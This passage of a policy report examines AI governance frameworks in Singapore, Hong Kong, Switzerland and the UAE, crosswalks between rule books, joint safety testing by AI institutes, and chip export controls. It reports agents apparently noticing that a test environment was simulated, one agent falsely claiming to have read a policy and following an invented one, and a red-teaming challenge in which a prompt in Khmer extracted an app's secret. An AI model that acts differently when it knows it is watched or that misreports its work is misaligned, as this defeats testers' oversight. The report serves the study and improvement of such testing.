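Singapore has written the most guidance. It published its first Model AI Governance Framework in 2019 and a second edition in 2020. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI* (2024) followed on 30 May and covers nine areas, including testing, incident reporting and the labelling of AI-generated content. On 22 January 2026 the digital minister launched a framework for AI agents at Davos (Ministry of Digital Development and Information, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026). IMDA, which wrote it, added company case studies in May. All these frameworks are voluntary, but companies remain legally responsible for what their agents do (Conventus Law, *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*).

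Companies can check themselves against Singapore's principles with AI Verify, a set of checklists and testing software that dates from 2022. IMDA's *AI Verify Testing Framework* has 11 principles, including transparency, safety and human oversight. Each principle has outcomes, steps towards them and the evidence needed to show that a company has taken those steps. For example, a company should tell people that its product uses AI, and the evidence is a copy of the message it sent them. For each step, the company ticks "yes", "no" or "N/A" and can add an explanation. There is no pass mark, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Primer* (2023). A foreign regulator can therefore read an AI Verify report without accepting Singapore's judgement of the product, but it has to judge the product itself.

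Hong Kong has no AI statute. In June 2024 its privacy commissioner published a Model Personal Data Protection Framework for organisations that buy AI systems and use them with personal data. It recommends more human oversight where the risk to people is higher. The framework is voluntary, although the privacy ordinance behind it is binding. Like the framework, the Digital Policy Office's *Hong Kong Generative Artificial Intelligence Technical and Application Guideline* (2025) has no legal force. It came out in April 2025, and a revised version followed that December. A government-funded research centre drafted the guideline for developers, service providers and users. According to the Hong Kong government's *Digital Policy Office releases Hong Kong Generative Artificial Intelligence Technical and Application*, it covers risks such as data leakage, biased models and errors.

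Switzerland has chosen to amend its existing laws sector by sector instead of copying the AI Act. In February 2025 the government decided to ratify the Council of Europe's AI convention. The convention doesn't bind companies directly, so Swiss law has to change first, as Mondaq's *No Swiss AI Act* explains. The justice ministry is drafting a bill on transparency, data protection, non-discrimination, supervision and risk assessment. The government had planned to consult the public on it by the end of 2026, but the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) now puts the consultation in spring 2027. In October the office published a guide for industry associations that want to write voluntary codes. For now, Switzerland has almost no frontier model rules of its own to match with other countries' rules.

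The UAE's national text, the government's *UAE Charter for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), is a list of principles that Managing IP's *AI regulation in the UAE* describes as non-binding. The Dubai International Financial Centre (DIFC), a free zone with its own commercial law and English-language courts, has firmer rules. Its Regulation 10 has applied to AI systems that process personal data since 1 September 2023, according to Clyde & Co's *DIFC enacts landmark regulation for autonomous and semi-autonomous systems* (2023). Companies must tell people about such systems and meet audit and certification requirements. The drafters borrowed concepts from the OECD, Britain and the EU, according to Mayer Brown's *AI Regulation in the DIFC* (2026), so a European company will find much of it familiar.

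The DIFC's rules may soon matter to more people. *UAE eases rules for financial free zones to do business on mainland* (Jain, 2026) reported in November that a new federal decree-law allows firms in the UAE's financial free zones to serve customers in the rest of the country. But the DIFC's Regulation 10 protects personal data, and the UAE's only well-known document on the dangers of frontier models comes from a company, G42. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists G42 among 12 developers with such policies.

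### Singapore's crosswalks

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. In October 2023 NIST and IMDA released a table matching it to AI Verify. A company could use one framework to help meet the criteria of the other, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Explaining the Crosswalk Between Singapore’s AI Verify Testing Framework*. The matches were loose. For example, the table pairs a single American outcome, having risk policies and following them, with Singaporean checks under nine headings (NIST, 2023).

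The next table covered ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for how an organisation manages AI. An accredited auditor can certify a company against it. The AI Verify Foundation's *Crosswalk* (2024) sorts the standard's 38 controls into ten rows. One row matches seven controls, from design documents to event logs, with checks under nine headings. A company can see from this where to look, but not which check would satisfy which control.

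IMDA's *Crosswalk Between NIST AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) is much more detailed. It matches each of the more than 200 actions suggested in NIST's advice on generative AI to at least one AI Verify check. However, 19 of those actions map to the same accountability check, so a company using the table to go from AI Verify to NIST's guidance could complete one check and appear to have taken 19 actions.

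Singapore seems to have no official table, or crosswalk, matching AI Verify to a Chinese standard. The AI Verify Foundation's *Resource Library* offers crosswalks only to NIST and ISO, and Tech Jacks Solutions, a consultancy that compares AI rules, found no formal crosswalk for China's rules. Singapore could propose one through the new AI cooperation mechanism between China and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, which was launched in Beijing (SESEC, 2026).

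A company could match AI Verify to a Chinese standard indirectly, through Singapore's ISO table, because China adopted ISO/IEC 42001 as a national standard in 2024. But that standard covers how a company organises its work, and China's internet regulator looks at other things when it decides whether a chatbot may open to the public.

International standards may offer a better route because both Americans and Chinese help write them. China's national AI standards committee mirrors the ISO one, as SESEC's *Report on the Second Standards Week of SAC/TC28/SC42* (2025) explains. The ISO committee met in Singapore in April 2026, and Singapore proposed a standard method for testing generative AI. Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026) expected more than 250 experts at the meeting, including Americans and Chinese. The proposal covers benchmarks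 (fixed sets of test questions) and red teaming (trying to make a model misbehave). Rajah & Tann's *Singapore Puts Forward New International Standard of Testing for Generative AI Systems* describes it as an approved work item, so the experts still have to agree on the text.

If they succeed, governments could use the same test even if they want different scores. That would be more useful than another crosswalk, which can only compare tests that already differ.

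### One test in four rule books

Suppose a developer has a new model that might help someone make a biological weapon. The developer wants to test the model for this danger and then release it in the EU, China, the United States and Singapore.

In the EU, the simplest way to meet the AI Act's testing duty is to follow the Commission's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. It covers four dangers in particular: cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. METR, an American non-profit that tests models, used the same four in its sample company policy, *Safety and Security Framework* (2025). Under the code, the developer must try hard to bring out the model's most dangerous abilities, for instance by testing a version that doesn't refuse harmful requests. It then sends the EU's AI Office a report on the model, usually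 with results from outside evaluators.

In China, regulators base the security assessment for public chatbots on a national standard, GB/T 45654, which sets numerical thresholds. According to Tech Jacks Solutions, testers ask the model 1,000 questions, and at least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable. They also ask 300 questions that the model should refuse, and it must refuse at least 285. It may refuse no more than 15 of 300 legitimate questions. The questions cover 31 risks, most of them types of forbidden content, including content that violates "core socialist values". China's AI Safety Governance Framework, revised in September 2025, discusses weapons and loss of control, but it is only guidance.

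The US federal government does not require developers to run the test. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish a safety framework and, when they release a new frontier model, a summary of how they assessed catastrophic risks. NIST suggests that before developers build highly capable models, they plan how to test whether the models could help with weapons or cyberattacks. Leung (2026), writing for a company that sells compliance templates, describes red teaming and a documented release decision as mandatory, but NIST's advice is voluntary. Many developers let outsiders test models before release. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) names several of these testers, including the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which looks at cyber, biological and chemical dangers.

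Singapore recommends a minimum set of safety tests before a language model's release. Its guide for companies that build applications covers five common risks: inaccuracy, biased decisions, undesirable content, data leaks and vulnerability to adversarial prompts. The guide doesn't cover weapons because it is for businesses, such as banks, that build chatbots on someone else's model. Singapore's safety institute studies the more serious dangers separately.

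| | EU | China | United States | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Binding; code of practice voluntary | Binding for public services | Binding in some states; federal advice voluntary | Voluntary |
| Main concern of the test | What the model could do in the worst case | What the public service says | Worst-case abilities, mostly cyber and biological | Whether an application is reliable and safe |
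| Who sets the pass mark | The developer, subject to the Commission | The national standard | The developer | Nobody |
| Evidence | Safety framework and model report, sent to the AI Office | Assessment and filing; officials can run their own tests | Published framework and summary; private results to CAISI | Completed checklist and test results |

The EU's and the US's rules match best. A developer could run one thorough biological test, put the full results in its report to the AI Office and publish a summary in California. It would still have to do work on manipulation for the EU, because American practice treats that risk more lightly. Both systems also have the weakness of letting each developer decide how much danger is too much. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that vague wording in these policies limits what a regulator can verify, and that seven of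 12 developers gave their internal auditors no role.

The match with China is poor even where the wording is close. A Chinese tester and a European one could both say that they had tested a model on "dangerous biological questions", but the Chinese tester would have counted how often it refused to answer, while the European would have measured how much dangerous knowledge it contained. A model can refuse 299 questions out of 300 and still contain the knowledge needed to make a poison, which matters greatly if its weights are public, because users can then train the refusals away. A model could also pass the Chinese test after answering 15 of the 300 questions it should have refused, which may be tolerable for insults but not for nerve gas recipes.

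European officials could use Chinese refusal scores as evidence about a chatbot's safeguards, but not about its abilities. Chinese officials would get little from a European report, since it would not cover most of the 31 risks on China's list. Either set of results could go into a Singaporean checklist. Singapore can easily accept evidence from anyone because nobody needs its approval.

### Can Hong Kong translate?

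Hong Kong's lawyers work in Chinese and English, under a common-law system that Americans understand, and many deal with mainland regulators every week. The city is therefore well suited to produce a bilingual table comparing the Chinese security standard, the American framework and the ISO standard. Neither its privacy commissioner nor its Digital Policy Office appears to have published one.

Washington would probably distrust what Hong Kong says about China, but a crosswalk requires little trust because anyone who reads both languages can check each row against the two texts. Hong Kong could therefore draft one well despite its ties to Beijing. Those ties would help if its drafters could ask mainland officials what an ambiguous clause means in practice.

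Hong Kong already has a working legal link with the mainland for personal data. Since December 2023, companies in Hong Kong and nine cities in neighbouring Guangdong have been able to send personal data to each other under a standard contract, with fewer formalities than mainland law normally requires. But the recipient may not pass the data on to anyone outside the region. The arrangement connects Hong Kong's rules only to the mainland's, and an American company gains nothing from it.

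Americans have also examined Chinese evidence in Hong Kong. For years, Beijing had kept American inspectors from checking the auditors of Chinese companies listed in New York, because the files might contain state secrets. In 2020 Congress threatened to expel those companies from American exchanges. The two governments signed an agreement in August 2022, and American inspectors then spent about nine weeks in Hong Kong reviewing the files of two audit firms. That December the US audit regulator announced it had obtained complete access for the first time.

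An AI version of the audit deal might have American specialists read a Chinese developer's test records in a Hong Kong office. The audit case suggests the city would be convenient for this, though its officials did little to bring about the deal. Beijing conceded because Chinese companies stood to lose access to American investors. Chinese AI developers have less to lose in the US, where export controls and suspicion already limit their business.

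Private contracts look more promising. A mainland developer and a foreign customer could sign a contract under Hong Kong law that sets which tests a model must pass, who runs them and who pays if the results are false. An arbitrator in Hong Kong could settle any dispute, and courts on the mainland and in most other countries will enforce the award. The contract would not oblige any regulator to accept the tests, but it would give the customer a reason to believe the results, because the developer would have to pay if it lied about them.

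### What a match can hide

Critics of crosswalks worry that two governments can agree on a word and mean different things by it. In China, part of what makes a model "safe" is that it doesn't contradict the Communist Party. An official table that paired China's content tests with Western safety tests would make censorship look more respectable, and might lead a foreign buyer to think that a high score on the Chinese tests meant protection from dangerous abilities.

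State access raises a similar problem. One AI Verify check concerns giving information to "relevant authorities". In Singapore that sounds harmless, but the same words would cover a Chinese company's filing with the internet regulator, which also polices speech. Chinese critics could reply that American intelligence agencies can compel American companies to hand over foreigners' data. A row called "cooperation with authorities" would show the rule books as matching without resolving either concern.

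In *Interoperability in AI Safety Governance*, written for the United Nations University, Chin, Raho and colleagues (2026) compared the rules of China, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom. They concede that terms such as "privacy" and "security" have no universally accepted definitions, so shared vocabulary is not enough. They propose that developers disclose how a system works and that each institution then judge it by its own principles. The proposal is sensible, but there is reason to be cautious about the report's optimism because it was funded by SenseTime, a Chinese AI company under American sanctions.

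Accountants found a good answer to the same objection decades ago. When Daimler-Benz listed its shares in New York in 1993, it had to publish a table reconciling its German accounts with American rules. The company had made a profit of 615 million marks that year under German rules and a loss of about 1.8 billion under American rules, so the table made clear that "profit" meant different things in the two systems. American regulators kept the requirement until 2007, when they began to accept accounts under international standards without a reconciliation.

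An honest AI crosswalk would, like Daimler's table, have a column for differences and leave blanks where one side has no counterpart. For biological weapons, it would put "refusal rate" beside "ability with refusals removed" and mark them as different measurements. For core socialist values, it would leave the Western column empty. Singapore's tables have no column for differences, and the one for generative AI has no blanks. That did little harm between two friendly governments with voluntary frameworks, but a table for Chinese rules in the same format would deserve the critics' suspicion.

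This reply works for content control, because a reader can see an empty cell and draw conclusions, but it works less well for state access, where the problem is who gets the evidence. Chinese law forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign law-enforcement bodies without permission, and American export controls restrict what technical data a US company can show to Chinese officials. A developer might know which document a foreign regulator wanted and still be unable to send it. The audit inspectors got past that obstacle only after the two governments signed an agreement, so mutual recognition of AI tests would probably need one too.

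## Testing AI models jointly

Governments that don't accept each other's test results could run a test together, so each can watch how the other arrives at a score. They would have to agree on a model, a set of questions and a way of marking the answers. Even then, two competent teams can test the same model and get different results.

### The steps of a shared test

| Step | What the testers do | What can stop them |
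|---|---|---|
| Choose a model | Pick a public model or borrow an unreleased one | Developers fear that rivals will learn about an unreleased product |
| Agree tasks and grading | Write questions and define a dangerous answer | A marking guide for questions about weapons contains the dangerous answers |
| Arrange access | Download the weights or use the developer's online service | Nobody can call back stolen weights, and an online service shows the developer every question |
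| Run the test in several places | Use the same version, settings and length limits | Some sites lack the chips or the permission to use them |
| Compare results | Exchange code and full transcripts | Transcripts of a hacking test can contain working attacks |
| Publish | Decide what outsiders may read | Results can embarrass a developer or tell criminals which model to use |

The quality of a test depends mostly on how much access testers have to the model. Testers who have a model's weights, its learned parameters, can run it on their own computers and retrain it until it stops refusing. Testers who use an online service can only send questions and read the answers. Unreleased models are the most useful to test, because developers can still fix them before release, but they are also the hardest to obtain. Joint tests of public models are difficult to arrange too. *The US and China Begin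 a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI, two American companies under the same laws, came close to agreeing earlier in 2026 to stress-test each other's public models but did not.

### The network of institutes

The governments with the most experience of joint testing belong to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. AI safety institutes and government offices from Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US launched the network in San Francisco on 21 November 2024, according to its mission statement (2024).

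In December 2025, the network's members met in San Diego and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The new name omitted "safety", which the Trump administration had already dropped from the name of the US institute. Two months earlier, the head of South Korea's institute, Kim Myuhng-joo, had said that cooperation remained strong despite changes in American policy, as Yoo (2025) reported in *Global AI safety bodies shifting focus to security risks*. But the US had not taken part in the network's joint test that July.

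The network still had the same ten members when it met in Seoul in July 2026, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Singapore therefore remains the only one of the four jurisdictions in it. The network had just finished its first guide to good practice, written for independent testers. It covers how to choose benchmarks, make results comparable, draw out a model's full abilities and keep logs. The members plan to write more guidance, especially on AI agents.

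The network's members have published less joint testing lately. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) found no joint exercise by the network after July 2025, although Singapore and South Korea have since published one of their own.

### What the joint tests found

| Test | Who ran the models | Models | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2024 | US, UK, Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B | School maths, reading comprehension, and questions in 14 languages |
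| February 2025 | Singapore; Australia and Japan repeated parts | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 | Up to 699 prompts on five kinds of harm, in ten languages |
| July 2025 | Singapore led on fraud and data leaks, the UK on cybersecurity; others ran variations | Two unnamed models acting as agents in Singapore's part | 156 tasks on fraud and data leaks, in nine languages; separate hacking tests |
| Published January 2026 | Singapore, South Korea | Three unnamed models acting as agents | 11 everyday office and customer-service scenarios |

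In the first test, the three institutes gave the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step through school maths problems. Singapore measured 89.9 per cent correct, the UK 94.8 and the US 96.4, according to Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024). The teams exchanged code and transcripts and found that they had set different limits on answer length and used different software to extract the final number. When Singapore corrected for this, its score rose to 96.2.

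The teams got different scores on the reading test, and no correction could remove the gap because nobody had made a mistake. The American team spent more time on its instructions and asked the model to reason first, and got 82.7. Singapore got 77.5 and the UK 73.3 with simpler instructions. Such gaps are a serious problem in tests for dangerous abilities, because a tester who makes little effort will report that a model is safer than it is. A government that wanted a clean result for its own company could get one by putting little effort into the test.

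Singapore led the second test and ran the two models in all ten languages. The other institutes helped translate more than 6,000 prompts and judged the answers in languages their staff spoke. Human reviewers found 85.1 per cent of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7 per cent of the other's. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, also had a third AI model mark the answers. It disagreed with the human reviewers on 18.9 per cent of the Japanese answers, 15 per cent of the Telugu and 10.6 per cent of the Mandarin. When they disagreed, the answer had usually opened with a warning but then given harmful help. For example, the AI judge accepted a reply about running a DNA test on a named person's hair because it included a caution, but the human reviewer rejected it.

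Canada's institute translated the Cantonese prompts into the Hong Kong dialect. Because Hong Kong was not in the network, the institute judged the answers by the laws and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. Some prompts no longer tested for anything harmful under Canadian law.

The third test gave AI agents simulated tools, such as email or a payment system. An agent passed if it refused a harmful task, or if it completed a harmless one safely, for instance by ignoring malicious instructions hidden in a file. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports average pass rates of about 46 per cent for one model and 23 per cent for the other. With 156 tasks, chance could move a rate of 46 per cent by about eight points either way. The two AI judges disagreed with the human reviewers in 15 to 41 per cent of cases, depending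 on the judge and the language. In at least seven English cases, an agent seemed to notice that its surroundings were simulated. This weakens any safety test, since a model that recognises a test may behave differently outside it.

Singapore and South Korea then tried to make the tasks more realistic. Each ran the same 11 scenarios ten times with each of three models, for a total of 660 runs between them. Singapore AISI's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) describes one agent that could not open a company's data-sharing policy, reported having read it, and then followed a policy it had invented.

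The best model completed 39 per cent of Singapore's runs without an error or a leak, but only 8 per cent of South Korea's. The institutes attribute the gap to differences in their set-ups and in the software around the agents. Both found the same model best and the same model worst. If a treaty had required agents to complete at least a quarter of their runs this way, the best model would have passed in Singapore and failed in South Korea. Joint tests can therefore help to rank models, but they are not yet reliable enough to enforce a fixed limit.

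Rivals would also argue about who runs the test. Adan and colleagues found that in the network's three exercises, the leading institutes also ran the models and built the analysis tools. Kenya wrote new fraud tasks for the third exercise, but there is no record that it or Canada ran a model in any of the three. American or Chinese officials would be unlikely to accept such a role in a test of each other's models. Singapore's testing software and the prompts from the February 2025 test are public, so anyone who doubts the results can repeat that test on the same open-weight models. If the models were closed, they would have to trust whoever had access.

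### China's institute and its contacts

Fu Ying has presented the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) as China's equivalent of a safety institute. It started in February 2025 on the sidelines of the Paris summit. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes it as a coalition of existing institutions that represents China abroad and advises the government. Its listed address is at Tsinghua University. Its leaders credibly claim official support, but its exact relationship with the government is unclear.

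CnAISDA is outside the network for several reasons. China had no such body when the network began, and had not signed the May 2024 Seoul statement on which the network was built. CnAISDA does not test models itself, so it would have little to contribute to a group of testers. Singer and colleagues also expected American politics to make contact difficult. There seems to be no public record of CnAISDA applying to join or of the members rejecting it.

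A foreign institute could instead work with one of CnAISDA's members. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and a research academy under the industry ministry all test models. Their work ranges from looking for content that Beijing thinks harms China's image to checking whether a model could help someone make dangerous chemicals. Singer and colleagues found the quality of this work sometimes unclear.

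Most of the known contact is unofficial. Xue Lan, one of CnAISDA's leading experts, helped plan the Singapore Consensus. In October 2026, a delegation from Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, briefed technical staff at OpenAI's headquarters, according to *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks of Advanced AI* (Maxwell, 2026). Neither contact involved testing a model together.

In Singapore's first red-teaming challenge, in late 2024, participants from nine Asian countries looked for biased stereotypes in language models. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025), an account by its organisers, argues that other countries could easily reuse the method. In the 2026 challenge, more than 80 people from 14 Asian countries, including China, tried to extract protected data from simulated applications. The partners included China's Concordia AI and Japan's safety institute,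 and the French and South Korean institutes sent observers. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) describes a participant who tried for more than an hour to extract an app's secret in English without success, but the app revealed it immediately when asked a simple question in Khmer.

This was a modest exercise with simulated applications. Nobody needed access to a secret model, and IMDA lists no American official among the partners or observers. But data leakage may be a good subject for a first joint test that includes China. Chinese authorities began building their own safety benchmark in July 2026 and want it to cover data leaks, according to *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026). Testing for leaks is useful to companies everywhere and would not show anyone how to make a weapon.

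### Singapore's agreements with American companies

On 14 October 2026 Anthropic signed an agreement with Singapore's digital ministry to hold technical exchanges on evaluating the company's models. Michael Sellitto, Anthropic's head of policy for the region, said that Singapore gets no priority access to unreleased models (Koh, *Anthropic signs MOU with Singapore on AI safety*, 2026). South Korea's institute also has an agreement with Anthropic to cooperate on safety evaluations, according to Digital Today's *Science ministry, Anthropic sign MOU on global AI safety and security* (2026).

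IMDA announced a partnership with Microsoft on 12 June, according to CNA's *Singapore deepens AI safety push with IMDA-Microsoft partnership* (2026). Singapore does not seem to have a similar public agreement with a Chinese developer. That and Singapore's investments may make it harder to persuade Beijing that the institute is neutral. GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, led a US$30 billion funding round in Anthropic in February 2026, so a poor test result for an Anthropic model could cost the state money. Singapore could reduce this concern by publishing its methods and letting another country's testers repeat its work.

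### The American inspections in Hong Kong

The 2022 audit inspections are the strongest precedent for examining a distrustful rival's records. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the US regulator of auditors, inspects firms in more than 50 jurisdictions, but China agreed to inspections only when its companies faced expulsion from American exchanges. Under US law, if the PCAOB found three years in a row that the Chinese authorities were blocking its inspections, companies that used the affected auditors could no longer trade on American markets. The PCAOB made its first such finding in 2021, and in August 2022 it signed a protocol with China's securities regulator and finance ministry.

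The PCAOB (2022) had set three conditions: its staff alone would choose which firms and audits to examine; they would see complete, unredacted files and keep what they needed; and they could interview anyone who had worked on the audits. The inspectors chose KPMG Huazhen, on the mainland, and PricewaterhouseCoopers in Hong Kong, and told the Chinese authorities only after the signing. The two firms held 40 per cent of the market for audits of US-listed companies by firms in mainland China and Hong Kong, according to Thomson Reuters' *U.S. Inspections Show Unacceptable Rates of Problems in Chinese and Hong Kong Audit Firms*.

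More than 30 PCAOB staff took part in the nine-week inspection in Hong Kong. The team was more than double the usual size and stayed about three weeks longer than normal. It examined eight audits, including some of large state-owned companies whose files Beijing had previously withheld. To test whether they could keep documents, the inspectors requested one batch halfway through and another at the end, and the Chinese authorities delivered both on time.

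The PCAOB reported the next year that its inspectors had found serious deficiencies in all four of the KPMG audits and three of the four at PricewaterhouseCoopers, where the auditors had not gathered enough evidence to support their conclusions. The poor results suggest that the access was real, since inspectors would probably have found better files in a staged inspection.

The PCAOB then withdrew its finding against China, but it decides every year whether it still has full access, as Linklaters' *China provides complete access to PCAOB to inspect audit firms* (2022) warned companies. Two weeks before the protocol, five of the most sensitive companies, all state-owned and including PetroChina and China Life, had announced that they would withdraw their shares from New York. An AI developer with a secret military customer might also prefer to give up a foreign market.

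### What an AI inspection site would need

Chinese developers publish few test results, so an inspection could reveal a lot. Nine leading Chinese companies released 857 models between 2021 and mid-September 2026, and only 31 had a published safety result that could be matched to the specific model, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The companies may have run other tests privately. Foreigners can already download and test many of these models, so inspectors would want access to what isn't public, such as unreleased models, internal test records and the engineers who wrote them.

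The files in Hong Kong described finished audits, and inspectors only had to read them. But inspecting an AI model requires running it on someone's chips, so the parties need to agree on who controls them.

| Where the model runs | Who holds the weights | Who can see the questions | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the developer's data centre, with testers connecting from the host country | Developer | Developer and testers | The developer could substitute a safer model |
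| On the host's computers | Developer and host | Host and testers | The host could copy the weights or lose them to a thief |
| On a sealed computer in the host's building | Developer, which wipes the copy afterwards | Testers | Both sides must trust the computer |

A leading developer would probably refuse to put its model's weights on the host's computers. A model the size of Llama 3.1 405B takes up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so a thief could carry it out on a portable drive. A sealed computer is more promising. The developer would load the model, the testers would load their questions, and only results that both had agreed on could leave the machine. Engineers from both sides would first have to inspect the hardware and software, and neither side could add anything afterwards. The Singapore Consensus treats secure outside testing of this kind as a research problem,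 so such a machine is unlikely to be on sale soon.

Inspectors would also need proof that they were testing the right model. The developer could give them a cryptographic hash of the weights, a short code that changes if anybody alters the file. If the code matches, the inspectors have the file that the developer registered, but they would not know whether the developer's customers use the same one. They could check a released model by putting the same questions to the public service and comparing the answers, but they would have to look at the developer's records for an unreleased one.

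The two governments also need to decide in advance who sees the results. The full transcripts could stay in the building while each government receives the scores and a short explanation. The host would need to know only that both sides had followed the procedure. A Swiss case shows why the governments should also agree on what to say in public. In 2018 Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, quoted a confidential finding by Spiez Laboratory, a Swiss federal institute, to cast doubt on Britain's account of the poisoning of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy. The chemical he named came from a control sample, which the international chemical weapons inspectors had included to check the laboratory's accuracy. The laboratory had done its job properly but was still drawn into a propaganda dispute.

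Developers would also need a reason to take part. In the audit case, Chinese companies wanted to stay listed on American stock exchanges. The most likely source of similar pressure on Chinese AI companies is the EU, which could restrict access to its market. But Europeans can download an open-weight model whether or not its developer cooperates, so the threat would work best on companies that sell an online service. American developers sell little in China, so they have no comparable reason to admit Chinese inspectors. An inspection site might therefore be used only for Chinese models, which would give Beijing less reason to agree to it.

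### Tests that contain dangerous knowledge

Critics of joint testing object that a good test of a dangerous ability is itself dangerous, because its marking guide describes the steps where amateurs usually fail and how to get past them. The transcripts would also show which phrasing got around the model's safeguards. Bringing in another country's testers would spread this information to more people.

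Testers can reduce some of the risk of sensitive material leaking by withholding part of it. UK AISI reports that Canada's institute recommends publishing a test's aims and methods but holding back test questions about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and hacking, along with the techniques that defeated a model's safeguards. This protects against criminals who read published reports, but not against a foreign government that is helping to run the test.

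Testers can also ask about harmless subjects that need similar skills. For example, they could test whether a model can guide a beginner through a difficult procedure with a safe microbe. If it can, it could probably help with a dangerous one too. The result is less certain than that of a direct test, but both governments could read every question without learning anything about weapons.

The objection is also weaker for some subjects than for others. The United States and China both have experts on chemical and nuclear weapons, so neither would learn much from the other's test questions. The greater danger is that the questions leak to someone else, and using a third country adds another place they could leak from. Hacking is different because any intelligence service could immediately use a working attack on widely used software. Governments would have good reason to leave hacking tests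 until last, or to use only flaws that software companies have already fixed.

### Which of the four could host

The UAE has the computing power for large tests, but its best chips come with American conditions meant to keep them from Chinese users, so Chinese testers would probably not be allowed to use them. The state also holds shares in OpenAI, one of the companies it would be testing, through its investment fund MGX.

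Hong Kong would suit inspections of Chinese records, as it did in 2022, because Chinese companies can bring files and staff there without leaving the country. It would be a poor place to test an American model. OpenAI and Anthropic have long declined to sell their services in the city, and its national security law gives the police wide powers to search electronic equipment, so an American developer would not take its weights there.

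Switzerland has the best background for small, secret tests. Spiez Laboratory already analyses samples for governments that distrust one another, under strict rules on handling evidence. The country also has the Alps supercomputer and belongs to neither rival coalition. But it has no safety institute, so it would have to hire people who know how to test a frontier model. It could start by lending a secure building to testers from other countries.

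Singapore is the only one of the four that could begin joint testing now, because its institute has led joint tests and its challenge has already brought Chinese testers together with staff from other safety institutes. It could repeat the data-leak test it ran with South Korea, this time with the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the American institute each running the same open-weight models on their own computers. Neither would have to reveal secrets to the other, and both would learn how much their scores differed.

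## Advanced chips and rented computing power in third countries

Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of advanced chips running for months, while testing a finished one takes only a handful. A government that controls the chips therefore has some say in who can build such models. The United States is in that position because Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the chips, although factories in Taiwan make them. American officials apply their rules to a chip wherever it goes after the sale. Other governments don't have to help enforce those rules, and Singapore, Dubai and Hong Kong owe much of their wealth to traders who buy goods in one country and sell them in another.

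### Why controls on chips leak

Whether an exporter needs a licence depends mainly on where a chip is going and who will use it, and both can change after the sale. A server sold to a company in Singapore may be in Shenzhen a month later, or it may stay in its rack while its owner rents it to a new customer. American officials can ask the buyer for documents, but they need the local government's permission to enter a warehouse in another country.

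Re-export, sending a chip on to a third country, is the oldest of these problems. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that the Operation Gatekeeper investigation had broken up a network that moved more than $160 million of Nvidia chips to China. The smugglers used false end-user certificates and sent goods through places such as Hong Kong, Malaysia and Singapore, according to Centre Law Group's *BIS Opens Door for Nvidia H200 & AMD MI325X Exports to China*. A Houston company and its owner pleaded guilty.

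A Chinese company can also buy chips through a foreign subsidiary and keep them outside China. The US has required a licence for such sales since November 2023. After the Trump administration stopped enforcing a broader Biden-era rule in May 2025, some exporters doubted that the requirement still applied. On 31 May 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, confirmed that it did, as *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains. The requirement applies wherever the subsidiary is, and Mondaq gives Singapore, the UAE and Malaysia as examples. BIS did not require legitimate data centres to switch off chips they already had, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* (2026).

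Remote access is the hardest to control because the chip stays where it is and its owner need not be Chinese. In November 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Indosat, an Indonesian telecoms company, had bought about 2,300 of Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips for a data centre in Jakarta, where a Shanghai company, INF Tech, was to use them. The arrangement appeared to comply with American export rules, which had developed around shipments of goods.

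| Route | What an inspector would find | US licence required |
|---|---|---|
| Re-export to China | An empty rack | Since October 2022 |
| Sale to a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary | The chips in place, with a Chinese parent company behind the buyer | Since November 2023 |
| Remote access by a company based in China | The chips in place and a foreign owner | Since 19 November 2026, above a threshold |

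Engineers can check a chip's location remotely by having a trusted server send it a request and time the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so the round trip between a server in Singapore and a chip in Shenzhen takes at least 26 milliseconds. The chip's owner can delay the reply but cannot speed it up, so a quick reply proves that the chip is nearby. Nvidia has developed optional software for this kind of check.

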